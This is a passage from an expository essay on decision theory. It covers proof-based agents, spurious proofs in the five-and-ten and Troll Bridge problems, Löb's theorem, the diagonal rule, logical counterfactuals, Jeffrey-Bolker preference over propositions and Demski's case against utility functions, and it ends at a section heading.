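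Two definitions could count as the same preference if the agent can derive the same utility function from both. This fits how the agent uses the definitions, but whether they count as the same would then depend on how long the agent searches, since a longer search might show that they agree when a shorter one could not. That is awkward if a preference is supposed to represent what an agent wants, as distinct from how well it reasons.

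By 2012 Nesov was trying a different answer in *Consequentialist Formal Systems*, where the preference is an entire formal system that chooses its theorems according to how proving them would affect utility. A reader soon found that the proposed axioms would let the system prove any statement if U had only finitely many possible values, and Nesov added a warning to the post. He never settled which object should count as the preference, and the objection still applies to the 2010 version.

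### Whether the facts need to be logical

The formalism treats a decision as the logical fact that a certain program returns a certain output. People often explain the newer decision theories by saying that an agent decides a logical fact and not just a physical event. Nesov thought this emphasis unnecessary. An agent could consider the physical event of making its decision, identify it by its position in space and time, and work out what it implies about near-copies elsewhere. The rest of the theory would stay the same.

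Another participant in the discussion thought this much less practical, because the agent would need to know the laws of physics and its own coordinates, and would still be deducing logical consequences from them. Nesov answered that people find their way home without a definition of where they are, because they take their surroundings for granted. A third participant noted that the physical version has no obvious way to describe how one purely mathematical object could control another. Nesov needs such a description if agents are to value anything definable.

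*On Functional Decision Theory* raises a similar question about the later theory in Yudkowsky's line. In that theory, an agent supposes that a mathematical function returns something other than its actual output, which is impossible. The paper asks why she shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes." This could have been true, since some possible agents do take both boxes. An agent who supposes it and knows the predictor is reliable will expect the opaque box to be empty. She reaches the same conclusion as Nesov's agent without reasoning from a mathematical falsehood.

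A reader of Nesov's October post proposed a formal version of something close to this. The agent's axioms would describe a function world(X) for every possible agent X. The agent would prove what the best possible agent does, then do the same. According to the reader, it could also prove facts about its own decision without contradiction. But the axioms would then state explicitly how the world depends on the agent, which Nesov wanted the agent to work out for itself. Kinds of agent are also possibilities that someone has to describe and evaluate, so both suggestions bring back some of the apparatus that the 2010 formalism was meant to make unnecessary.

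## False premises and spurious consequences

A proof-based agent can't prove two conflicting results for one action if its theory proves only truths and it has time to combine the proofs. It can still prove a single spurious result, one that holds only because the agent won't take the action, whatever the action's merits. An agent that finds such a result may avoid the action because of it, which makes the premise that it takes the action false.

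### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example is about as simple as a decision can be. An agent may take $5 or $10, and it wants as much money as possible:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 5:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The correct consequence statements, that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10, both have short proofs. But suppose that before it finds those, the agent finds a proof of the statement F, "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0". It then compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. The first half of F is true because world() returns 5, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the 10. So the agent makes an absurd choice even though every statement it has proved is true.

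The mistake can also go uncorrected. *Embedded Agency* points out that a bad belief about an option can keep the agent from taking it, and an agent that never takes the 10 never sees the payoff that would show the belief was wrong.

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes the same danger in Newcomb's problem. A contrived proof system might list "one box yields 0" and "both boxes yield 1,000" at the beginning. The agent would then take both boxes, which would make the first statement true. So besides deriving only valid statements, the system has to reach the natural ones before the spurious ones.

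### Löb's theorem

It may seem unlikely that a proof of F would exist for the agent to find. Löb's theorem, which came up earlier with the program that proves its own output, shows how one can. With □φ written for "the theory proves φ", the theorem for Peano arithmetic and stronger theories of the usual kind is:

If the theory proves □φ → φ, then the theory proves φ.

A theory can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, though the condition looks harmless because most people trust arithmetic in this way. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that the theory is consistent, and by Löb's theorem a theory that proved this would also prove that 0 = 1.

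The proof uses a self-referential statement ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if ψ is provable, then φ". If the theory proves ψ, that proof can be verified within the theory, so the theory also proves □ψ. Together, ψ and □ψ imply φ. This reasoning can be formalized within the theory, so the theory proves □ψ → □φ. Combined with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. The theory therefore proves ψ, and so it proves φ.

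Applied to the $5 and the $10, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the theory proves F.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of F before it finds a proof that taking 10 yields 10.
3. The agent takes the 5.
4. Since world() returns 5 and the agent doesn't take the 10, F is true.

If the theory can carry out these steps, it proves □F → F, and by Löb's theorem it proves F. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5. The argument never uses the fact that taking the 10 pays 10.

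The second step is the weak one. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that the agent can get from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it" only if it knows a good deal about the order of its own search, and this knowledge is what harms it. If the step were always available, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the 10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

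*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes a variant that makes the step secure by having a separate program supply the agent with proofs. This program looks for a proof that taking the 5 is best, and the agent acts on any such proof that is valid. By Löb's theorem, the program finds one. Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, concludes that not every source of valid arguments is safe for an agent to use.

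### Limiting or ordering the search

Slepnev's original agent searches all proofs up to a length limit before it chooses. With a high enough limit, this solves the five-and-ten problem, because the search also finds that taking 10 yields 10, and the agent can't prove two results for one action. But the limit has to allow for both the natural proof and the longer proofs that a conflict would make possible. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev calls the limit a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program alone.

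Trusting the shortest proofs won't always rule out spurious ones, because spurious proofs needn't be long or contrived. Suppose someone inserts a long, pointless calculation just before world() returns 10. The natural proof now has to work through the calculation, but the spurious proof about the 10 stays about as long as before, because it depends only on the agent not taking the 10. Slepnev adds that if the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof might lead the agent to take the 5, which would be the right choice by accident.

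Benson-Tilsen works out exactly which search orders are safe for an agent that knows its own order and can find any proof that exists. For each action, the agent tests the possible results one at a time and stores the first one it can prove. Its choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first result it tests for each action. It takes the 5 if it starts with "taking 5 yields 5" and "taking 10 yields 0", but takes the 10 if it starts with the best conceivable result for both actions.

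The second order works because the agent would take an action that its theory had refuted, which can't happen if the theory proves only truths. Benson-Tilsen shows that no other order guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are.

### The diagonal rule

Nesov's repair has the same effect but is explicit. Before comparing results, the agent checks whether the theory proves that the agent won't take some action. If so, the agent takes that action at once. The rule is named after the diagonal argument in logic. A program can defeat any predictor it can simulate by finding out the prediction and doing something else, and here the agent does this to its own theory. People also call the rule "playing chicken with the universe".

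In Slepnev's 2011 model, the agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program ever stops. The agent uses it to find out whether a statement has a proof of any length. If the theory proved that taking the 10 yields 0, it would also refute "I take the 10", because it already proves that taking the 10 yields 10. The rule would then make the agent take the 10, so the theory would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if the theory is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent finds only the natural statements. The agent still fails if some action has no provable result.

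No real computer has a halting oracle. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats this as acceptable in a definition of the best choice, because nobody has to run the definition. Nesov gives a finite version. If the natural proofs in a problem have length at most L, combining them with a spurious proof of the same length would produce a refutation of the action only slightly longer than 2L. The agent therefore searches far enough to cover refutations of that length and acts contrary to any prediction it finds about itself. This requires knowing L in advance, and a commenter pointed out that extending the search changes the agent's program, which might make the natural proofs longer. Nesov agreed that this could happen and said the method needs a bound on L that still holds when the search is extended.

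Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) removes the need to know L. The agent searches until it has proved one consequence statement for each action, and notes the length L of the longest proof. It then looks for a proof shorter than 10^L that it won't take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. In simple problems 10^L is enough, because even a spurious proof must include a statement of what it is about, and so is probably longer than the world program. The method fails if the spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the natural ones. Slepnev hadn't found a problem where this happens but expected that somebody could construct one.

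The rule has a drawback even where it works. Benson-Tilsen describes the agent as deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and doesn't know whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* allows spurious statements instead. An action the agent doesn't take may imply several different results, but the design is supposed to ensure that this never leads to a worse outcome. The post leaves the proof to the reader.

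The rule is also limited in what it can evaluate. It protects an agent that is reasoning about its own choice, because the agent can defy a proof about itself. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens when the search is about somebody else's choice. Take a program that always returns Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. One can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't return Medium, and therefore that returning Medium would pay 3. The search may then report Medium as the program's best option, although High pays more. The report doesn't affect the program, which still returns Low.

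People often judge choices that others have already made. A chess commentator who knows which move a player chose can still say that another was better. The diagonal rule gives no account of such judgments. They also count against the reply that the question is a bad one because a program with a fixed output has no options. Soares and Fallenstein take this reply seriously and ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

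### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem is harder to fix, because an agent can follow the diagonal rule and still make the wrong choice. The agent gets 0 for staying on the near side of a bridge and 10 for crossing it. But if the agent's theory is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge as the agent crosses, which makes crossing worth −10. In this example the theory is in fact sound, so crossing is safe.

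The agent can't prove that crossing is safe, since it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. Instead, it proves that crossing is a disaster. Let T be the statement "if I cross, utility is −10", and suppose the agent has an oracle and applies the diagonal rule to crossing first.

1. Suppose the theory proves T, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent didn't cross because crossing looked better, since it has −10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The diagonal rule must have made it cross, so the theory proves that it doesn't cross.
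3. The theory can check that it has this proof, and that the rule then makes the agent cross. It therefore also proves that the agent crosses, and is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and utility is −10.

This argument derives T from the assumption that T is provable. The theory can reproduce the derivation, so by Löb's theorem it proves T. The agent does not cross and gets 0, while a program that always crossed would get 10.

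The diagonal rule doesn't help because the theory never refutes "I cross". The theory only shows that the agent would cross if arithmetic were inconsistent, and not otherwise. T is true of the agent, because an agent built like this wouldn't cross unless something had gone badly wrong. That doesn't justify staying, though, since the agent stays only because it has proved T. The five-and-ten problem has the same circularity. Crossing a bridge doesn't make arithmetic inconsistent. Someone deciding whether to cross wants to know what would happen if they crossed and arithmetic stayed as it is, but logical implication can't hold arithmetic fixed.

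### Conditional probabilities

An obvious alternative is to replace "if I do this, utility is that" with the probability of each result given the action. This avoids the trivial truths. Someone who thinks she has a small chance of taking the 10 can still be certain that taking it would pay 10, and her doubt that she will take it doesn't make any other result likely.

The trouble returns when an agent is sure what it will do. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, so it is undefined if the action has probability zero. An agent with an accurate enough description of itself and a deterministic world gives probability zero to everything it won't do. Benson-Tilsen considers the natural counterpart of the diagonal rule: immediately take any action that has probability zero. In the leading framework he discusses, this might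 only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal. Uncertainty about the surroundings doesn't help much. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

One could give the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no action has probability zero. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post proposed this for Newcomb's problem, with an independent chance for each copy of the agent. Slepnev replied that the copies' random actions would have to match. If an agent that normally takes both boxes takes one by accident, the predictor's copy has probably still taken both, so the opaque box is probably empty. Taking one box then looks worse than taking both. Soares and Fallenstein give a more general example, an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it takes that action,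 it has probably been damaged, so the action is evidence of a bad outcome.

The Evidential Blackmail problem shows how an agent can lose money by choosing the action that would be the best news. An investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real, and who can predict the investor perfectly, demands $100 million if there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or if there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. Once the investor receives the demand, paying implies that there is no scandal, and refusing implies that there is one. It would therefore lose $100 million if it paid and $150 million if it refused, so it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Averaged over the chance of a scandal, an investor that pays such demands expects to lose $100.2 million, and one that refuses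 them expects to lose $0.6 million.

Plain implication doesn't avoid this problem. Once the demand has arrived, "if I pay, I lose 100 million" and "if I refuse, I lose 150 million" both follow from the rules. The agent avoids it only if it chooses a policy before it sees the message and then keeps to it, as Soares and Fallenstein recommend.

Conditional probabilities don't solve Troll Bridge either. Suppose an agent gives probability one to everything its theory proves and zero only to what it refutes, and takes any action it gives probability zero. If the theory can prove that the agent works this way, the four steps still work almost unchanged. The theory proves T, so the probability of −10 given crossing is one.

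### Logical counterfactuals and functional decision theory

Philosophers usually evaluate "if she had taken the train, she would have been on time" by considering the possible world most like ours in which she took the train. This won't work for "if agent() had returned 10", because a program with fixed code returns the same output in every possible world. *Embedded Agency* calls such suppositions "counterlogicals", and *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, calls them "counterpossibles". A theory of logical counterfactuals would explain which conditionals with such suppositions are true, without making them all true.

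Functional decision theory, the later theory in Yudkowsky's line mentioned earlier, needs such an account. Levinstein and Soares (2020) present it to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The agent asks which output of its decision function would turn out best, rather than which physical act would. Anything else that implements the same function would give the same output, just as two calculators multiplying the same numbers give the same product. Levinstein and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

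A graph is a simple way to represent what depends on the agent's decision. The agent's decision function is one node, with arrows to everything that depends on it, and the agent evaluates each option by changing the node's value and following the arrows. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player might get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Against an exact copy, both players' moves depend on the same node, so cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1. Against an opponent that matches the agent's move 80% of the time, cooperating gives an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates in both cases.

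The arithmetic is easy once the graph is drawn, but Soares and Fallenstein doubt that anyone knows how to draw it in general. The other player may run the same algorithm in a different programming language or in a disguised form. It may base its move on a rough model of the agent that doesn't include the agent's code. A detailed physical description contains only molecules, with no node for an algorithm. Proof search handles much of this automatically, which is why Nesov preferred it to writing the dependences into the problem statement. But proof search uses implication again, which brings back the problem of the program that always returns Low. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein judged neither version satisfactory and weren't sure that a satisfactory one exists.

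When reasoning from a false premise, it is hard to decide which other facts should change. If a calculator had shown 392 for 17 × 23 because it was broken, a second calculator would still show 391. If it had shown 392 because 17 × 23 really was 392, the second would show 392 too, but it is unclear what 17 × 24 would be, or whether 392 would still be even. In ordinary logic, this false premise and the rest of arithmetic together imply every statement. A useful answer has to let the change affect the second calculator but not the rest of arithmetic.

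Nesov's definitions of action and utility determine which conditionals the theory can prove, but not where an agent should stop. The five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge both show that an agent can go wrong by acting on those conditionals. The diagonal rule is an extra instruction to the agent that neither definition implies. So the claim that an agent can work out its options from definitions alone needs a further rule for choosing among true implications, and nobody has derived that rule from the definitions.

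Demski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, suggests asking which rule an agent would choose for itself. Sandy can bet on remote digits of pi with Omega, who can predict her behaviour but not the digits. Omega will offer her good odds only if she would pay after losing. Once the digit is known, Sandy can logically rule out the case in which she would have won, so paying looks like a pure loss and she refuses. Omega foresees this and never offers the bet. Sandy would therefore do better if her way of evaluating "if the digit had been different" didn't change as she learned more mathematics.

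Demski has the agent treat logical consistency as a matter of chance. In the agent's model, a random process may label a set of statements inconsistent, with a probability of 1/4 at the first step that halves at each later step, for a total of 1/2. The agent decides in advance what it will do for every series of observations and consistency results, so it counts worlds that are in fact impossible alongside possible ones when it compares policies. Demski acknowledges that Omega already relies on some notion of counterfactual and may be forcing that notion on Sandy. He also calls the random model a very rough approximation. The model gives the agent a stable set of alternatives, but it reintroduces a space of worlds, now including impossible ones, that Nesov had hoped to derive.

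## Jeffrey and Bolker's theory of preference over propositions

Proof-based agents go wrong because they connect an act with its results only by implication. Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), connects them by probability. Acts, states and results are all propositions, and the agent has a degree of belief in each and a degree of desire for each. Ethan Bolker worked out the axioms in 1966 and 1967.

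### Desirability

Savage gives a refreshing swim with friends as an example of a consequence. In his scheme, its value doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that a swimmer may get cramp and may then drown, so how much one wants the swim depends on how likely one thinks these outcomes are. The same goes for almost any result, since nobody knows for certain what it will lead to. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might be an exception.

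Jeffrey's theory therefore makes the value of a proposition depend on the probabilities of the different ways it could be true. If X and Y can't both be true, then

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose X has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, and Y has probability 0.3 and desirability 0. Then "X or Y" has desirability (2 + 0) / 0.5 = 4. If the agent learned that one of the two was true, she would give X probability 0.4 and Y probability 0.6, and 4 is the average of their desirabilities with those weights. Desirability measures how good it would be to learn that a proposition is true. A tautology is no news, so Jeffrey often sets its desirability at zero, which gives good news positive desirability and bad news negative desirability.

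In Bradley's account of the theory, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. "I take the umbrella" is true either with rain or without it, and its desirability is the average of the two cases. If the chance of rain is 0.4 either way, taking the umbrella is worth 7 and leaving it is worth 6, as in Savage's table. But the probabilities can differ between acts, and the same result can have different values in different states. The theory can therefore easily handle Bradley's health insurance example, which was awkward for Savage. The agent can think illness more likely if she buys insurance and can value the same income differently when she is ill. She also doesn't need to know what each act would lead to in each state, as long as she has probabilities for the results.

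The formula implies that an agent can reasonably want something without wanting what logically follows from it. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2, one ticket in a million wins $1 million, and the agent cares only about money. "I win" has a desirability of 999,998. It logically implies "I buy a ticket", which has a desirability of −1 because buying a ticket almost always means losing $2. Belief works differently, since she must think that buying a ticket is at least as likely as winning.

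### What the axioms require

Like Savage, Bolker starts from a ranking and proves that suitable numbers exist, but his ranking is of propositions instead of acts. The propositions form a Boolean algebra, meaning that it contains the negation of any proposition in it and the result of joining any two with "or". The algebra is complete, so it also contains the results of joining infinitely many incompatible propositions. It is atomless, so any proposition in it, except a contradiction, can be divided into more specific ones, for example by adding whether the swimmer gets cramp. The agent ranks everything in the algebra except the contradiction, and the ranking must satisfy three main conditions.

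Averaging requires a disjunction of two incompatible propositions to fall between them in the ranking. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) illustrates this with a choice of museums. Someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty should rank "one or the other" below the first and above the second. If the two are equally good, "one or the other" must be equally good too.

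The impartiality axiom concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Take two incompatible propositions that the agent likes equally, say with desirability 5, and join each to a third with desirability 0 and probability 0.2. If the first has probability 0.1 and the second 0.3, the results are worth about 1.7 and 3. The more probable proposition raises the average more, so the results are equally good only if the two propositions are equally probable. The axiom requires the test to have the same outcome whichever third proposition is used, provided the agent isn't indifferent between it and the other two. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that this axiom makes sense only to someone who already accepts the averaging formula, which is supposed to be derived from it. He adds that one of Savage's postulates has the same fault.

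Continuity roughly means that preferences don't jump suddenly. If a series of propositions approaches a limit that is strictly better than some proposition B, then the later members of the series must also be better than B.

Bolker's theorem is that any ranking that meets these conditions can be represented by two functions. One is a probability P. The other, v, adds up over incompatible propositions as probability does, but can be negative. The agent ranks propositions by the ratio

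U(X) = v(X) / P(X)

The desirability formula follows because v(X or Y) = v(X) + v(Y) and P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y). A commenter on the post by Herrmann and colleagues asked why anyone needs the theorem, since one could just add the desirability formula to the usual axioms of probability. That is simpler for anyone willing to take beliefs and desires as given, but the theorem is useful to people, especially economists, who think that preferences are more basic or easier to observe.

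### Preferences may not fix probabilities

Savage's theorem gives each agent exactly one probability function, but Bolker's usually doesn't. Suppose X and Y are the only possibilities, each has probability 0.5, and their desirabilities are 1 and −1. The resulting preference ranking also fits probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 with desirabilities of 2/3 and −2. The table also divides X into two parts, X₁ and X₂, because the example may seem trivial with so few propositions.

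| Proposition | First P | First U | Second P | Second U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| X | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| X₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| X or Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both sets of numbers satisfy the formula and rank the propositions in the same order. In the first set, X₁ and X₂ are equally likely, but in the second, X₁ is twice as likely as X₂. We can't tell from the agent's preferences which set is right.

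The general rule, with ⊤ for a tautology, is that one can replace P and U with

P′(X) = P(X) · [cU(X) + d]

U′(X) = [aU(X) + b] / [cU(X) + d]

for any constants that satisfy ad − bc > 0 and cU(⊤) + d = 1 and make cU(X) + d positive for every X. The example uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. The first condition ensures that U′ rises whenever U does, which preserves the ranking. The second keeps the total probability at one. It also means that the probability of anything exactly as desirable as a tautology never changes, which is why X₂ stays at 0.25. If c = 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and the unit of the utility scale change, as in Savage's theory.

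Bolker and Jeffrey explained that Jeffrey's theory leaves probabilities less determined than Savage's because its agent has fewer preferences. Savage's agent has preferences between gambles that attach any result to any event, including a gamble in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Her choices between bets on X₁ and X₂ would show which she thought more likely. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions, each with the probability she actually gives it. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory, because nobody has to imagine impossible gambles.

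Probabilities become unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then only c = 0 keeps cU(X) + d positive. Broome complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey explains clearly what is special about the preferences of an agent whose desirabilities are unbounded in this way. The explanation can't be that some things are immensely good, since a scale with no limit in one direction can always be converted into a bounded one. Another way to make probabilities unique, which Herrmann and colleagues mention in the discussion of their post, is to take judgments such as "X₁ is as likely as X₂" as basic, alongside preferences.

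The looseness is mostly harmless for a single agent, because her acts rank the same under either set of numbers, but it matters more when one compares people. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all satisfy expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everybody prefers, then social utility is the sum of individual utilities. To prove this in Jeffrey's theory, Broome has to assume that everyone's utility is unbounded in both directions and that people's preferences are largely independent of one another. Without these assumptions, it may be impossible to convert people's probabilities so that they agree, and the theorem can fail.

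### Good news and good choices

Jeffrey's original rule was to choose the act with the highest desirability. Broome tests it on a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin who thinks much as you do. You each get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. If you think there is a 90% chance that your twin will do what you do, being nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and being nasty has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

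Broome thinks acting on these numbers would be a mistake because your choice is evidence of what your twin will do but doesn't influence it. Whatever she does, you get more by being nasty. He finds the same structure in economic policy. If a government expands the money supply, the result is more employment if the public didn't expect the expansion and inflation if they did. If it doesn't expand the money supply, the result is no change if the public expected this and a depression if they didn't. Expanding is better whatever the public expects, but the public usually predicts correctly, so Jeffrey's rule favours not expanding.

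Broome's solution is to treat the theory as an account of value and not of choice. It would be better for you if you were nice, and you would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to be nice. In his view, this is a real sense of "better" that causal decision theory can't express. He says valuation must eventually connect with decisions, but the connection can be indirect, as when a government works out how good various outcomes would be for its citizens before deciding anything.

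Herrmann and colleagues also distinguish a framework, which represents what an agent believes and wants, from a rule for choosing. Jeffrey's rule, "choose the act with the highest desirability", is evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist can keep the same propositions and probabilities but evaluate an act by supposing that someone intervenes to bring it about. So objections to Jeffrey's rule don't by themselves count against making propositions the objects of preference.

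### Richness and austerity

Herrmann and colleagues defend the framework as suited to an agent who regards herself as part of the natural world. They call this view subjective naturalism, and it has two requirements. The model must contain every proposition the agent can consider, including those about herself (richness), and nothing she thinks impossible (austerity). Both requirements depend on how the agent believes the world works, so someone who believes in magic can have magic in her model.

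Savage's theory fails both requirements. His agent gives probabilities to states but not to her own acts, so she has no opinion on whether she will take the umbrella. She also has to rank every function from states to consequences. Herrmann (2023), who introduced the two requirements in the dissertation *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, notes that ten states and ten consequences produce ten billion acts. One of these acts might bring nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and peace if it doesn't. Jeffrey had objected to gambles like this in Ramsey's theory because anyone who took one seriously would have to change her ideas about war and weather so much that her preferences would no longer mean anything.

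In Jeffrey's framework, "I take the umbrella" is a proposition like any other, and the agent can believe it to some degree. The algebra contains "it rains and there is a nuclear war", but it doesn't have to contain an act that makes the weather cause wars. Averaging excludes propositions with probability zero. If Y had no chance of being true, "X or Y" would be exactly as good as X, but averaging requires it to fall strictly between X and Y.

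A commenter replied that Savage's theory can be rich too, if its definitions are stretched. A state could be whatever combines with an act to give a consequence, and needn't be a state of the outside world. This may help with richness, but the agent must still rank every function. Herrmann concedes that Jeffrey's framework is only close to rich, because it doesn't represent how an agent works out which propositions she can make true. In his dissertation, he proposes that an agent sees herself as controlling a set of alternatives if their probabilities track how desirable she finds them.

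Austerity prevents an agent from evaluating options she is certain she won't take. If she is certain that she will take the $5, she gives "I take the $10" a probability of zero, so the proposition drops out of her ranking. She then can't compare the two options, though she also won't wrongly conclude that taking the $10 pays nothing, as the proof-based agent might.

When a commenter raised the general point about counterfactuals, the authors replied that this is mostly an advantage. They imagine someone who repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and one empty, and sees afterwards what was in both. The useful content of "I should have gone into room B" is about the future, though it sounds like a claim about what could have happened. If the money was in B this time, it may be in the corresponding room next time. Similarly, a chess commentator who says that another move was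 better could be giving advice to other players. The authors admit that not every counterfactual can be explained like this, and the explanation doesn't help an agent who faces the five-and-ten problem only once.

### The empty box

The commenter then raised the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. *Coherent Care*, an essay by Abram Demski, describes a form of it in which you see that the large box is empty. The predictor would have filled it if you were someone who would leave the small box even after seeing the large one empty. Once you have looked, you are certain the large box is empty, so an austere model leaves out the possibility that it is full. You can only choose whether to take the small box, and both causal and evidential decision theory recommend taking it. Agents who would leave it end up richer, because they normally see a full box. The commenter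 suspected that an austere agent would get at most $1,000 the first time and could adopt a better policy only for later rounds.

According to Demski, Herrmann's answer in conversation is that the two sides are answering different questions. Ordinary theories evaluate acts given what the agent now knows, while updateless theories evaluate policies. Demski thinks this concedes too little. He argues that one should test a way of choosing by seeing how well it does in the problem. He also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so its later choices shouldn't undermine its earlier ones. But he accepts that assessing a policy requires some set of starting probabilities, whereas an ordinary theory can use the agent's current beliefs instead.

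Herrmann's answer protects the framework. Before the agent looks, "the large box is full" has a positive probability, and she can rank propositions about which policy she will follow. She loses the money only if she discards that ranking after looking and starts again from her new beliefs. Whether she should do this is a question about rules for choosing and for changing one's mind that Savage's agent also faces.

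### Repairing Savage instead

One could also keep Savage's scheme and try to make it more realistic. Gaifman and Liu give the example of someone who decides to fly to a nearby city and finds at the airport that the flight is cancelled. Arriving by plane at the planned time is impossible in that state, but Savage's constant acts require something of equal value to happen there. Gaifman and Liu's version uses only two constant acts and still gives a utility to every feasible consequence, meaning one that some act produces in an event that isn't negligible.

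Gaifman and Liu also derive the probabilities without Savage's assumption about infinity. His proof requires that, for any infinite series of events, "at least one of them happens" is also an event with a probability. He found this requirement peculiar, because he didn't insist that probabilities add up over infinite series, but he saw no way to avoid it. Bolker makes a similar assumption by requiring a complete algebra, so Gaifman and Liu assume less than he does on this point.

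Their agent also has one definite probability function, which Jeffrey's usually lacks. But this requires keeping Savage's "cut-and-paste" acts. Given any two acts and any event, there must be a third act that matches the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't. So if one available act would lead to war and another to peace, the agent must also rank an act that leads to war if it rains and peace if it doesn't. The repaired theory is more austere than Savage's but less austere than Jeffrey's. The choice between it and Jeffrey's depends largely on whether one minds impossible acts more than indefinite probabilities.

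### Probability in place of proof

Neither Jeffrey nor Nesov starts with a table of acts and states, and both let the agent reason about her own act. Both also need her to be unsure what she will do. Nesov needs this because an agent who proves she won't take an action can prove anything about it, and Jeffrey because an impossible act has no desirability.

The most obvious difference is that Jeffrey's propositions have probabilities. Nesov's agent can't use "Leaving the umbrella gives either 10 or 0", but Jeffrey's agent treats it as a disjunction and averages the two values, weighted by their probabilities. Jeffrey's agent can also handle a fallible predictor, because the formula can include a 90% chance that the twin will match your choice.

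Jeffrey's theory also treats logically equivalent propositions as the same. Broome describes propositions as sets of worlds, so all the truths of arithmetic are a single proposition with a single desirability. Nesov has to distinguish "U is the number world() returns" from "U = 1,000,000". Jeffrey's framework can't represent that distinction unless we add worlds that are possible only from the agent's point of view, as Herrmann suggests in a footnote.

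The theory doesn't cover how an agent works out what her acts lead to. In Newcomb's problem, she has to supply the probability that the opaque box is full if she takes only that box. The formula uses this probability to calculate a desirability, but she could have got it from long observation, from a proof that the predictor runs her own program, or from a guess. Bolker's axioms require only that her ranking be consistent. Nesov's account is mainly about how to get from a description of the situation to a statement about results, a step that Jeffrey's theory assumes is already complete.

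## Whether possible worlds are still needed

An agent who ranks propositions might derive her ranking from a utility function over possible worlds. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues that she doesn't need such a function. Abram Demski calls his post orthodox because it keeps the usual combination of probability and expected utility. He objects to a stronger view, which he calls reductive utility and has mostly heard in conversation.

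### Three assumptions about worlds

Demski attributes three tenets to reductive utility:

1. A world is a physical configuration of the universe. There is some basic stuff, such as quarks, and the facts about it settle everything else.
2. A rational agent's utility is a function of worlds. Once the world is fixed, nothing about its value remains uncertain.
3. A program can compute this function.

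He thinks the first tenet is wrong to start by describing the universe from outside, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere". An agent's beliefs are about whatever she can think about. She infers both tables and quarks from experience, so she has no reason to treat quarks as more basic. Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms suit an approach that starts from the agent's beliefs, because they mention only propositions, none of which is a complete description of the universe.

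Under the second tenet, if worlds are arrangements of quarks and the agent values beauty, the utility function has to include a method for finding beauty in quarks. The tenet also doesn't allow for someone who knows all the facts but is still unsure what is good. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition has to agree with the desirabilities of its parts, but the agent can start with either. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but easy to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

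People accept the third tenet because an agent apparently has to calculate with her utility function to use it. Demski replies that the tenet rules out some very simple preferences.

### The button

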